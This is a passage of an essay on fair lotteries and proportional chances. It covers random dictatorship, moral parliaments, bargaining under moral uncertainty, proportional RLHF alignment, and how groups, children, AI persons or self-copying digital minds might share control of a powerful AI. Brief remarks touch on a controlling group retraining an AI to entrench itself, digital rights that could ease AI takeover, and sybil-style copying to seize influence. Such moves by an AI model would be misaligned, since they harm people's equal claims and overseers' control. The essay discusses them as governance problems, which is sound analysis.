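Suppose there is also an option C, which all 100 people rank second. Each person values their first choice at 1, their last choice at 0 and C at 0.9. Random dictatorship never picks C, because nobody ranks it first. The draw is therefore worth 0.6 to A's supporters and 0.4 to B's, so everyone would prefer C, which is worth 0.9 to each of them. Gibbard also proved that, with three or more options, the only strategy-proof rule that never produces a lottery everyone would swap for another is dictatorship by one fixed person.

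Majority rule doesn't pick C either. A beats C by 60 votes to 40, so A's supporters get everything and B's get nothing. The ballots don't show how good a compromise C is, because people would rank the options in the same order even if C were worth only 0.1 to each of them.

With more camps, rankings can be enough to identify a compromise. Suppose 40 people want A, 35 want B and 25 want D, and all of them rank C second. C then beats A by 60 to 40, B by 65 to 35 and D by 75 to 25. That makes C a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. Random dictatorship gives C no chance. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's theorem, no strategy-proof rule always picks the Condorcet winner.

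A maximal lottery sets the odds so that, if we draw one option from it and one from any other lottery, a random voter is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, a blog post by lorxus, gives a proof that a maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. But voters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, and when 60 people want A and 40 want B, B gets no chance. The outcome is random only when majority preferences are tied or form a cycle, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

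### A parliament of moral theories

Random dictatorship cannot select C unless people agree on it before they vote, but it gives them a reason to do so. Under majority rule, the 60 who want A can get it without negotiating. When they face a 40% chance of B instead, they will settle for C, which is worth 0.9 to them.

Newberry and Ord (2021) use this incentive in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. In their proposal, a person who doesn't know which moral theory is true imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose new options, and then each casts one vote. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this "proportional chances voting" rather than "Random Dictator" because the randomly drawn vote may be for a compromise that the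 delegate reached with others.

In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner.

| Theory | Delegates | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40 | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters too, but not of clams | 30 | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10 | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is always wrong | 20 | Linguine or curry |

If Kira followed the theory she finds most likely, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If her delegates voted without negotiating, the pie would have a 40% chance of being chosen, and the last 20 votes could go to either of the other dishes. But there are strong objections to the pie under three of the theories, to the clams under one, and to the curry under none. Newberry and Ord think the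 delegates would most plausibly agree on the curry.

The prospect of a draw protects small parties because any vote may be the one that counts. The other 90 delegates therefore have reason to find something that the 10 delegates for all animals can accept. A theory's delegates can't gain power by claiming that everything is at stake, since their number depends only on Kira's credence in the theory. But they can give way on matters they care little about in return for votes on others.

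A theory has no claim to a good, so Kira isn't unfair to it if she gives it no chance. A lottery in her head is therefore justified only if it leads to better decisions. Newberry and Ord propose doing without the draw itself: the delegates negotiate and vote *as if* a draw will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. Real voters would soon realize that no draw takes place, but Kira can assume that her imaginary delegates don't.

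Newberry and Ord say that this version continues to resist the tyranny of the majority. I think that is true only when a compromise is available. If Kira had only two dishes to choose from, and 60 delegates wanted one and 40 the other, they would have nothing to negotiate and the 60 would win, just as under majority rule. The 40 would have been better off with a real draw. The as-if version also brings back a familiar problem of majority voting. If a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then the parliament chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Newberry and Ord accept this as a major theoretical defect.

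Even with a real draw, both sides have a reason to break a deal. Suppose the two camps agree to vote for C, which everyone values at 0.9. If only A's supporters break their promise, A wins with a 60% chance and C with 40%, which is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 to them. If only B's supporters do, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94. Each side does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other side does, but if both do so, they are back at 0.6 and 0.4. This happens because the rule is strategy-proof, so voting for one's favourite remains the best policy even after promising not to. A thought experiment can assume that delegates keep their word, but actual voters would need an enforceable contract, or a rule that replaces the draw with C if everyone consents, which would let a single person block the deal by refusing.

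### Dividing the money instead

Kira can't compromise by ordering 40% of a pork pie, because three of her theories forbid any pork, but a charitable donation can be split between theories. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe Jane, who wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. If those were 60% and 40%, she would give 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, and wouldn't need a draw.

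A proportional split can be wasteful. In another case, one of Jane's theories tells her to fund fertility treatment, so that more people are born, and the other tells her to fund contraception, so that fewer are. If she gives half to each, the effects cancel out. Both theories think that malaria nets are worth something, so Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the proportional split only as the default, from which the theories can bargain. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The values are

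first theory: 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

second theory: −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

An even split between fertility treatment and contraception is worth 0 to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among deals using John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the default. Giving everything to malaria nets is worth 3 to each side, for a product of 9, the highest available.

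If Jane's credences are 60% and 40%, the default is worth 2 to the first theory and −2 to the second. The first theory therefore has less to gain from a deal, which gives it a stronger bargaining position. Under the same formula, the product is highest when about 12% of the money goes to fertility treatment and 88% to nets. The larger credence still affects the split, but hardly any money is wasted.

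For choices that can't be split, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals Jane's credence in it. The theories can make contracts before the draw. In one case, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory counts every animal equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. If each has a 50% chance of deciding, the draw is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither shaft is worth 18 and 9, so both agree to it. (The values given in the paper are 16 and 8, which seems to be a slip, but the conclusion is the same.)

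Sometimes no deal is possible. Suppose someone has 10% credence that they should push George in front of a trolley to save two strangers, and 90% credence that this would be seriously wrong. The lottery gives George a 10% chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer a second version, which keeps the bargaining but then takes whichever option the draw would be most likely to select. This spares George, but it gives the theory with 10% credence no influence when no deal is possible.

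### Training a model on people who disagree

Developers of AI language models face a similar problem when the people who judge the models' answers want different things. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators look at two answers at a time and say which is better. The developer uses their choices to give each answer a score, or reward, and then trains the model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, says that

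chance that an evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rewards. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider what happens when 50% of evaluators plus a tiny fraction prefer answer 1. Its reward is then very slightly higher. But a model that maximises its expected reward should give answer 1 every time, so almost half of the evaluators have no influence on the result. If a few of them change their minds, the model switches completely to answer 2.

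Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) replaces the single score with a search for a maximal lottery, which is a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in a majority comparison. With only two answers, it also always picks the more popular one, even if the margin is small.

In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes the result less extreme. If the original model gives both answers equally often, and 60% of evaluators prefer answer 1, the trained model's odds of giving answer 1 are (60/40)^(1/*b*), where *b* is the size of the penalty. When *b* is 1, the model gives answer 1 exactly 60% of the time. When *b* is 0.1, the value Kim and colleagues used in one of their tests, it gives answer 1 about 98% of the time.

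Kim and colleagues propose two axioms for treating evaluators more proportionally. Let *w* be the share of evaluators who rank an answer first, and π the probability that the model gives that answer.

- **Population-proportional alignment:** π/*w* must be at least α for every answer, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that can depend on the evaluators' rankings. If α is 1, every answer gets exactly its share. If α is 0.5, an answer that 40% of people rank first must appear at least 20% of the time.
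- **Population-bounded manipulability:** however a group misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite answer can't exceed γ₁*w* + γ₂, where γ₁ is above 0 and the two γs add up to 1. Only a group that includes everybody can therefore make its favourite certain.

RLHF and NLHF violate both axioms. Random dictatorship satisfies both as fully as possible (α = γ₁ = 1), because every answer gets its exact share and no group can increase its own share.

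The trouble is that random dictatorship requires knowing everyone's first choice, and comparisons of two answers at a time don't reveal this. Kim and colleagues prove it with two populations that look identical in every comparison:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | A third each: A–B–C, B–A–C, C–A–B | Two thirds A–B–C, one third C–B–A |
| Prefer A to B | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Prefer A to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
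| Prefer B to C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Random dictatorship (A, B, C) | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |
| Kim and colleagues' algorithm (A, B, C) | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |

Kim and colleagues' algorithm uses the comparisons to set an upper bound, *u*, on each answer's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks A first prefers A in every comparison, so A's share of first choices can't be larger than the smallest share of people who prefer it to any other answer. In the table, *u* is 2/3 for A and 1/3 each for B and C. The algorithm gives each answer a probability in proportion to its *u*. The bounds add up to 4/3, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Each answer's probability is guaranteed to be at least a fixed fraction of its share of first choices. That fraction is 1 divided by the sum of the bounds, which is 3/4 here. When there are only two answers, the bounds equal the exact shares,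 so a 60/40 split produces 60/40 odds.

The missing information can even help. In the earlier case where everyone ranked C second, C loses to A by 40 to 60 and beats B by 60 to 40, so its *u* is 0.4, the same as B's. The algorithm gives A a 43% chance and B and C 29% each, which amounts to choosing C two times in seven and otherwise holding the 60/40 draw. Both camps are better off than under random dictatorship if C is worth 0.9 to everyone and worse off if it is worth 0.1, but the algorithm gives the same chances in either case.

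Like any method that relies on comparisons, the algorithm cannot guarantee an α above 2/*M* in every case, where *M* is the number of possible answers. For 20 answers, that is only 0.1. The algorithm is also not strategy-proof. In the same example, B's supporters could raise B's chance from 29% to 40% by pretending to rank C last. However, a group with a share *w* can never push its favourite's chance above (1 + *w*)/2, which is 70% for a group of 40%, though the limit is often much tighter.

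Developers can also choose a point between proportionality and majority rule by multiplying each *u* by e^(β*u*) before working out the odds. When β is 0, this is the original algorithm. As β grows, the most broadly supported answer's chance approaches 100%, and a 60/40 split becomes 92/8 when β is 10. No rule can fully satisfy both ideals, because majority rule gives the 40% no chance.

### What the experiments found

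Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings. They measured the win rate, which is how often people would prefer the recommended film to one picked at random, and α, which is the lowest ratio of any film's probability of being recommended to its share of first choices.

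They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One test used ten questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated evaluators. The others used 52,000 general prompts and a simulated population split 80/20. The two groups disagreed either about whether answers should be written for a schoolchild or a PhD student, or about whether answers should be friendly or unfriendly. In these tests, the win rate is against the original model, and the standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler relative of RLHF.

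| Test | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: α | Proportional algorithm (β = 0): win rate | Proportional algorithm (β = 0): α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (RLHF) | 77.8% | 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colours (DPO) | 85.7% | 0.00 | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Level of expertise (DPO) | 77.0% | 0.13 | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Style (DPO) | 84.8% | 0.38 | 84.0% | 0.50 |

NLHF did about as well as RLHF on films, with a win rate of 77.1% and an α of 0. As β increased, the algorithm's win rate on films rose to 77.8% and its α fell to 0. The algorithm was also harder to manipulate. When a group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite film rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points with RLHF, 1.2 with NLHF and 0.09 with the algorithm at β = 1.

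The film results match the theory well, but the language model results are weaker. With only two groups, the algorithm should in theory reach an α of 1. It reached 0.14 for expertise, hardly better than DPO. If the 20% minority was the group that lost out, it got its preferred kind of answer about 3% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noise, since another model, GPT-4.1, judged which group each answer suited. They regard the results as initial evidence that the method can work at a larger scale.

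A low win rate is partly a result of proportionality itself. Suppose 60% of a model's users want one kind of answer and 40% want another. If the model always gives the more popular kind, 60% of users get what they want. If it instead picks at random for each user, with 60% and 40% chances, only 52% do. If the model asked each user which kind they wanted, everyone could get the answer they prefer.

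### Sharing control instead of drawing for it

Asking each user is like giving Hirose's two hungry people a loaf each instead of tossing a coin to decide who gets both loaves. A chance is at best surrogate satisfaction of a person's claim, so we should ask how much control of an AI people could divide among themselves before we ask who should hold tickets in a lottery for it.

A model's *outputs* are the easiest part to divide, since different users can get different tones, languages and political assumptions from the same system. This works as long as an answer mainly affects the person who asked for it, which isn't true of an answer that helps someone write malware.

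*Compute*, the processing power needed to run and train models, is divisible, like Jane's fortune. Groups with 60% and 40% of the claims could each run a copy of the model on their share of the chips. But half the chips may not be half as useful. If a training run needs the whole cluster, the cluster is as indivisible for that purpose as a kidney. The groups might also undo each other's work, as Jane's two charities did, and would then do better to agree on a common project.

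Groups could also divide control by domain, with one setting the rules for schools and another for hospitals. This works best if they care about different things. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a case by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which someone faces two choices, and each of her two moral theories assigns much higher stakes to a different one. Suppose each theory assigns a value of 10 to following its recommendation in its high-stakes choice and 1 in the other. Tossing a separate coin for each choice gives each theory an expected total of 5.5, but letting each theory decide its high-stakes choice gives both 10. If both groups care most about the same domain, they will still disagree over who should control it.

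Groups can divide control over time by taking turns, with one group in charge for six months out of every ten. But the group in charge might retrain the system to ignore everyone else. Turns really divide control only if nobody can change the AI in ways that the next group can't reverse.

Other decisions can't be divided. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, it can't keep 40% of them secret for the people who objected. A single system that acts for everyone in an emergency can follow only one instruction at a time, and it can't be both on and off if two groups disagree about shutting it down. Fairness gives us a reason to draw lots only for decisions like these. Even then, people should look for a compromise first, such as publishing a smaller model. If many similar decisions are coming up, the groups can divide them six to four instead of leaving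 the split to chance.

That leaves mainly single, irreversible decisions, where a bad result also does the most damage. If 10% of people want to release a system that the other 90% expect to cause a catastrophe, a proportional draw gives the release a 10% chance, the same odds George faced beside the trolley track. Broome, who would let five lives outweigh the fairness of a coin toss, could say that avoiding the catastrophe also outweighs the fairness of this draw.

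## Population or persons: what equal chances to control a shared AI would mean

Suppose three groups share an AI system and face a decision they can't divide, such as whether to publish its weights. They have found no compromise, and neither option is dangerous enough to rule out a lottery. The groups have 100, 400 and 900 members, and everybody agrees that all 1,400 people should have equal chances. This agreement doesn't settle the odds, because people could want an equal chance of at least three different things.

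People might want everyone to have the same chance of being in the winning group, in which case each group gets a one-in-three chance, whatever its size. Or they might want everyone to have the same chance of being drawn personally, in which case each person's chance is 1/1,400 and a group's chance is its share of the population. If the winning group then votes on what to do, they might want everyone to have the same chance of casting the deciding vote, in which case a group's chance should be proportional to the square root of its size.

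| Group size | Same chance of being in the winning group | Same chance of winning the draw | Same chance of casting the deciding vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 7% | 17% |
| 400 | 33% | 29% | 33% |
| 900 | 33% | 64% | 50% |

If two people in different groups swapped places, the odds in all three columns would stay the same. All three lotteries therefore pass the anonymity test that Muñoz uses for equality, so that test gives no reason to prefer one over another.

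### Where the square root comes from

Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946 for the UN General Assembly, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. He wanted to give people in large and small countries the same influence. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) sets out the mathematics.

Suppose a group has *n* members, and each is equally likely to vote for either of two options, independently of everyone else. One member's vote decides the result only if the others split evenly. If there are 2*r* others, the chance of this is

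C(2*r*, *r*) / 2^(2*r*)

because there are 2^(2*r*) equally likely ways for them to vote, and C(2*r*, *r*) of these are even splits. In a large group, this is close to √(2/(π*n*)), so someone in a group four times as large is half as likely to cast the deciding vote. To find a member's chance of casting the deciding vote in the *winning* group, we multiply by the group's chance of winning the draw:

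(group's chance of winning) × √(2/(π*n*))

This is the same for everyone if each group's chance of winning is proportional to the square root of its size. For groups of 100, 400 and 900 people, the square roots are 10, 20 and 30, which add up to 60, so the groups get chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

| Group size | Chance of deciding the group's own vote | Overall chance, equal odds for groups | Overall chance, proportional odds | Overall chance, square-root odds |
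|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 900 | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The argument works better for a lottery than for a council, where a member's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives an example with four jurisdictions that have 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The jurisdiction with 2 votes can never change the result, and the other three have equal power. In a lottery with the same weights, the smallest jurisdiction would have a 7% chance of winning.

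Penrose's assumption that people vote like independent coins is much harder to accept. If it were true, a member of the group of 900 would get the result she voted for only 51.3% of the time when her group won the draw, compared with 50% when another group won, since its members would also be voting at random. The assumption that justifies the square root therefore makes winning the draw almost pointless.

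In real groups, people's opinions tend to be correlated. Grimmett considers a case in which support for an option could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, with every level equally likely. The chance of casting the deciding vote is then 1/*n*, which falls faster as the group grows than the square-root formula implies. To give everyone the same overall chance, the lottery would have to give each group odds proportional to its size, and each person's chance would be 1/1,400.

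This is closer to what happens in elections. Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-toss model on data from the United States and Europe and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. They found that the chance of casting a deciding vote was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, and concluded that weights in proportion to population are basically fair and that square-root weights are unfair to people in large jurisdictions. In *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, Kirsch and Langner (2012) work out the best weights under other assumptions about how voters influence one another.

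It's also doubtful that we should equalise people's chances of casting a deciding vote. In another of Grimmett's cases, every group leans two to one, but nobody knows in which direction. Even splits are then so rare in large groups that equalising those chances would mean giving the group of 900 almost the whole chance of winning. Yet its members would agree with their group's decision about two thirds of the time, just as members of the smaller groups would. If people mainly want the winners to do what they would have done, equal odds for the three groups would be fairer here. With realistic voters, then, proportional odds are better than square-root odds if we care about deciding votes, and equal odds for groups are often better if we care about how often people get their way.

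### How far the rescue cases help

Equal odds for groups correspond to Taurek's coin toss, and proportional odds to Kamm's and Timmermann's lotteries. No one in the rescue debate defends square-root odds, because rescue cases don't involve voting.

The analogy with Taurek's coin is weak because a swimmer who reaches the boat keeps his life whether or not he agrees with the others on board. A member of the winning group may detest its leaders, and if they ignore her, she gains nothing from her group's victory. Equal odds for groups make the most sense when the members of each group agree on what they want, as when everyone in one group wants the model's weights kept secret.

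Proportional odds are easier to defend here than in a rescue, where they would make each of the 900 nine times as likely to live as each of the 100. Broome would object to that. Control is worth less to each person when more people share it, whereas a life is worth no less to someone because 899 others also survive. If the winners share control equally, a member of the largest group has a 64% chance of getting 1/900 of it, and a member of the smallest has a 7% chance of getting 1/100. On average, each gets 1/1,400. If each group had equal odds, a member of the smallest group would get nine times as much on average as a member of the largest.

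Rescue cases are less useful for thinking about the losers. The people who aren't rescued die, but people who lose a draw for an AI have to live with what the winners do. Muñoz mentions the objection that majority rule gives too much power to members of a persistent majority, but sets it aside because rescues happen only once. The objection could apply to a shared AI, because a group that controls a powerful AI could keep itself in power.

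Many people might not want to gamble for control of a shared AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think most would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none, although the average is one life either way. They also imagine everyone putting their name in an urn, drawing a name, and taking over that person's position. The poor would gain on average, but a few of them would only swap places with the rich, and people who favour redistribution usually want less inequality. Giving everyone an equal chance of ruling the rest would likewise leave power unequal. The three groups should therefore first agree on rights that no winner can take away, and draw lots only for what remains.

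### Who draws the boundaries

Unlike people stranded on rocks awaiting rescue, people who share an AI can regroup before the draw. Suppose the 900 split into nine groups of 100. If every group has an equal chance, their combined chance rises from 33% to 82%, because they now make up nine of the eleven groups. If chances are proportional to the square root of group size, it rises from 50% to 75%, because nine groups of 100 have a total weight of 90 instead of 30. If chances are proportional to group size, it stays at 64%.

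If a group's weight depends only on its size, only proportional odds prevent people from changing their combined weight by splitting or merging. For splitting and merging to make no difference, a group of *n* people must have the same weight as *n* groups of one, which makes weight proportional to population. If everyone splits up as far as they can, the other two lotteries give the same result, because each of the 1,400 one-person groups has a 1/1,400 chance.

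States can't split up so easily, but using them as the groups has its own problems. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how countries could share votes in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If every country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving countries votes in proportion to the square root of their population would reduce a hundredfold gap to a tenfold one. Forethought favours giving larger countries more votes.

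Borders also determine who has no chance at all. Forethought would limit the project to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global vote. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought adds that expanding control from one person to a hundred million multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while expanding it from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This may be a reasonable way to estimate how many moral outlooks a project would include, but it doesn't justify excluding people outside the coalition, whose claim to a chance doesn't shrink because many others already have one. Selecting people by country would also include the 31% who approve of authoritarian rule in the likely member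 countries, while excluding everyone elsewhere who rejects it.

### Who gets a ticket

If the three groups have equal odds, someone who belongs to two of them has a 67% chance of being in the winning group, which gives people a reason to join more groups. If each person has one ticket instead, people who belong to several groups can assign it to one group or divide it between them, as in the lotteries for overlapping groups.

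A baby on a rock can benefit from rescue as much as an adult can, but couldn't use control of an AI. In a draw between groups, children could add to their group's chance while adults made the decisions. Suppose 500 of the 900 are children. The group's chance in a proportional lottery is 64% if the children count and 44% if they don't. Children can't count towards square-root odds, because they will never cast a deciding vote.

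Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to include them. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still be exposed to its risks, so fairness requires that she share in its benefits. But this is a claim to benefit, and giving the adults around her a better chance of control would not reliably satisfy it.

Future people can't have tickets, since nobody knows how many there will be, and the winner may help determine the number. If we counted them anyway, groups could improve their odds by promising to have more descendants. Reserving a fixed share for them would be easier. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) suggests something similar for past generations, who might get more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Forethought wants the first arrangement for governing AGI to last only a set number of years before countries renegotiate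 it. That would probably help future people more than a ticket would, because some of them could take part in the new negotiations.

An AI system could have its own lottery ticket only if it could have a claim. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that it could, even if it had no conscious experience. They rely on John Rawls's account of a person as someone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. They don't think current systems meet this standard, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately design them to.

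Even then, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would not treat artificial persons exactly like human ones, partly because personal identity works differently for them. This matters for a lottery because the organisers have to know how many persons there are. One model may run as thousands of instances, and it's doubtful that an instance lasting only a few minutes could be a person in Rawls's sense.

We might also be unsure whether an AI system is a person. The blog post *Debatable AI Persons* describes hypothetical systems with a 15% chance of being conscious persons who deserve rights. If we treated them as full equals, we would have to save two of them instead of one human. We could instead weight their rights by that probability. In a proportional lottery, each system would have 15% of a ticket and the human would have a full one, so two systems would have a 23% chance of being rescued instead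 of the human.

That seems reasonable only when there are few systems. A million of them would have a 99% chance against our 1,400 people, even if there were an 85% chance that none of the million was a person. If the systems are so similar that either all of them are persons or none are, it would be better to apply the 15% once. The organisers could first hold a draw with a 15% chance of counting the systems, and then hold a proportional lottery. The systems' chance could then never exceed 15%, however many there were. But if they are persons, that chance would be far too small.

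### Making more people before the draw

The proportional lottery was attractive in a rescue because every newcomer improves their group's odds. Nobody in those cases can create more people to rescue, but digital minds could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020) point out that copying software is quick and exact, so growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. Suppose the group of 100 consists of digital minds, and the other two groups stay the same size.

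| Size of the first group after copying | Equal odds for groups | Square-root odds | Proportional odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 33% | 67% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 33% | 86% | 99% |

Giving every group the same chance prevents this only if copies can't register as new groups. Weighting groups by the square root of their size slows it down, but the justification for that weighting assumes that members vote independently, and identical copies don't.

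Bostrom and colleagues warn that copies could likewise outvote humans in a democracy. They think a society with minds that can be copied would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new ones, or let people buy influence by paying for copies. A proportional lottery would require the same choice, and the third option would weight people's chances by wealth.

A commenter in *Ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, a forum discussion about emulated human minds, argues that giving each copy a vote would greatly limit how many legal copies people could make, although copies might be very useful. *Personhood for digital minds is good* proposes giving digital minds other rights but no vote, because we don't yet have tools to stop "sybil attacks", in which one actor poses as many. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also sees a case for letting digital people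 own property, make contracts and sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over. These rights would protect digital minds from some abuses, but a digital person who had them could still object to having no lottery ticket.

The organisers could instead fix the register of ticket holders as of a past date, because groups would rush to make copies before a future one. Forethought wants to fix countries' votes for a similar reason: otherwise, the country whose population grew fastest could seize power. A register suits a single draw held soon, but it becomes less fair if the groups keep using it. If the first group grew to 100,000 people with separate lives and opinions, they would still share only a 7% chance. Forethought acknowledges this tension.

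Another remedy is to give an original and all its copies one shared ticket. If one of the 1,400 people makes nine copies, each of the ten has a chance of 1/14,000, so copying doesn't raise their combined chance. Shulman and Bostrom think we would probably adopt some such rule if humans could duplicate themselves, so it need not express a prejudice against digital minds. They also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person.

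Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience, but they also allow limits on the political power of illegal copies. A rescuer could therefore count ten copies as ten people, while the organisers of a draw for control of an AI gave them one ticket to share. New copies would have little reason to object if they agreed on everything. But after twenty years of separate lives they might disagree about how to use the AI, and it would be hard to justify giving each of them only a tenth of a ticket.

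A rule about copies would also be easy to evade. Someone could pay for new minds that aren't copies but share her opinions, so those minds would have to share her ticket too. In a version that Bostrom and colleagues describe, voters divide their voting rights with any new person they create, including biological children, so that each "clan" keeps the same total. If a single mother divided her vote equally with her three children, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote, while a single mother's only child would have half. That is hard to reconcile with the equal standing of persons. It would be better to apply the rule only to copies and other minds made to order, though it may be hard to tell which minds those are.

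Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to give digital minds more votes the faster they run. If votes were proportional to speed, a thousand copies running at a thousandth of normal speed would together count as one person. But one mind running at a thousand times normal speed would count as a thousand people, so people could still gain influence by buying faster hardware.

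Even without any cheating, digital minds with good claims to a ticket could one day vastly outnumber humans. If there were 9,999 of them for every human, a proportional lottery would give humans one chance in 10,000 of controlling everything. Shulman and Bostrom consider dividing resources in that ratio instead, which would give digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. They think the total would be so large that 0.01% could be more than 90% as good for humans as having all of it. The division would give humans the same average share as the lottery, but with certainty. The harder problem, as Shulman and Bostrom recognise, is to stop the more powerful side from taking the rest later.

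## Contribution or being affected: other grounds for a bigger chance

Giving every person one ticket takes no account of who paid for the AI or who has most to lose from it. A country that bought most of the chips may think its people deserve better odds than people who paid nothing. People whose jobs or safety depend on the AI may also want better odds, whether or not they paid for it.

### Why contributing might earn better odds

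The argument from desert is that people who make a good possible have a stronger claim to it, like Piller's worker who put in most of the hours. The argument from incentives is that if people who pay nothing get the same odds as those who pay, few will pay, and there may be no AI to share. A country that could build a system alone can also stay out of a shared project, and it will join only if it gets enough in return, regardless of what it deserves.

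The right measure of contribution depends on which of these arguments we use. Suppose a poor country gives 5% of its income and a rich one gives 1%, but the rich country's payment is ten times as large. If bigger chances are a matter of desert, the poor country seems to have the stronger claim, because it gave up more. If they are meant as an incentive, the bigger chance should go to whichever country would give more in return for it. If they are meant to persuade countries to join, what matters is how well each could do without the other, so a small country that makes one essential machine might be able to ask for a lot.

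In Taurek's volcanic island example, the southerners might fairly insist on lower premiums, which gives some support for matching odds to payments. When odds follow contributions, each party gets the chance it paid for. But we can also match the two by fixing the odds first and then charging each party accordingly.

### Votes for use, equity and shares

The nearest historical model is Intelsat, which the US and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members put in capital and earned a return on it, but their votes depended on how much they used the system. At first, Intelsat estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting the domestic calls raised the American share because of places like Hawaii and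 Guam. The US started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes guaranteed it at least 50.5%.

On most questions, then, the US could not lose a vote. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so the US had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. In practice, members agreed unanimously on most things. The US got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, and the agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40%, however much it used the system.

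Intelsat is a weaker precedent for rewarding contribution than it might seem, because a country that made more calls also had more to lose if the satellites failed. Allocating votes by use is therefore about as close to allocating them by stakes as to allocating them by financial contribution.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI and ties votes to equity. Nine founding countries would invest in proportion to their shares. The US would have 52%, and the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have 15% between them. The project would sell another 23% in stages and reserve the last 10% for countries in good standing, which are those that agree to stop training frontier models themselves. That agreement is also a contribution if the aim is to avoid a race.

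Countries in good standing would get half of the reserved equity in equal amounts and the other half in proportion to population. Suppose 100 countries with a total of 5 billion people qualified. A country of 5 million would get 0.055% of the project and a country of 500 million would get 0.55%. The larger country would have 100 times the population and get ten times the share, as under Penrose's square-root rule. The match would not be exact for other population sizes.

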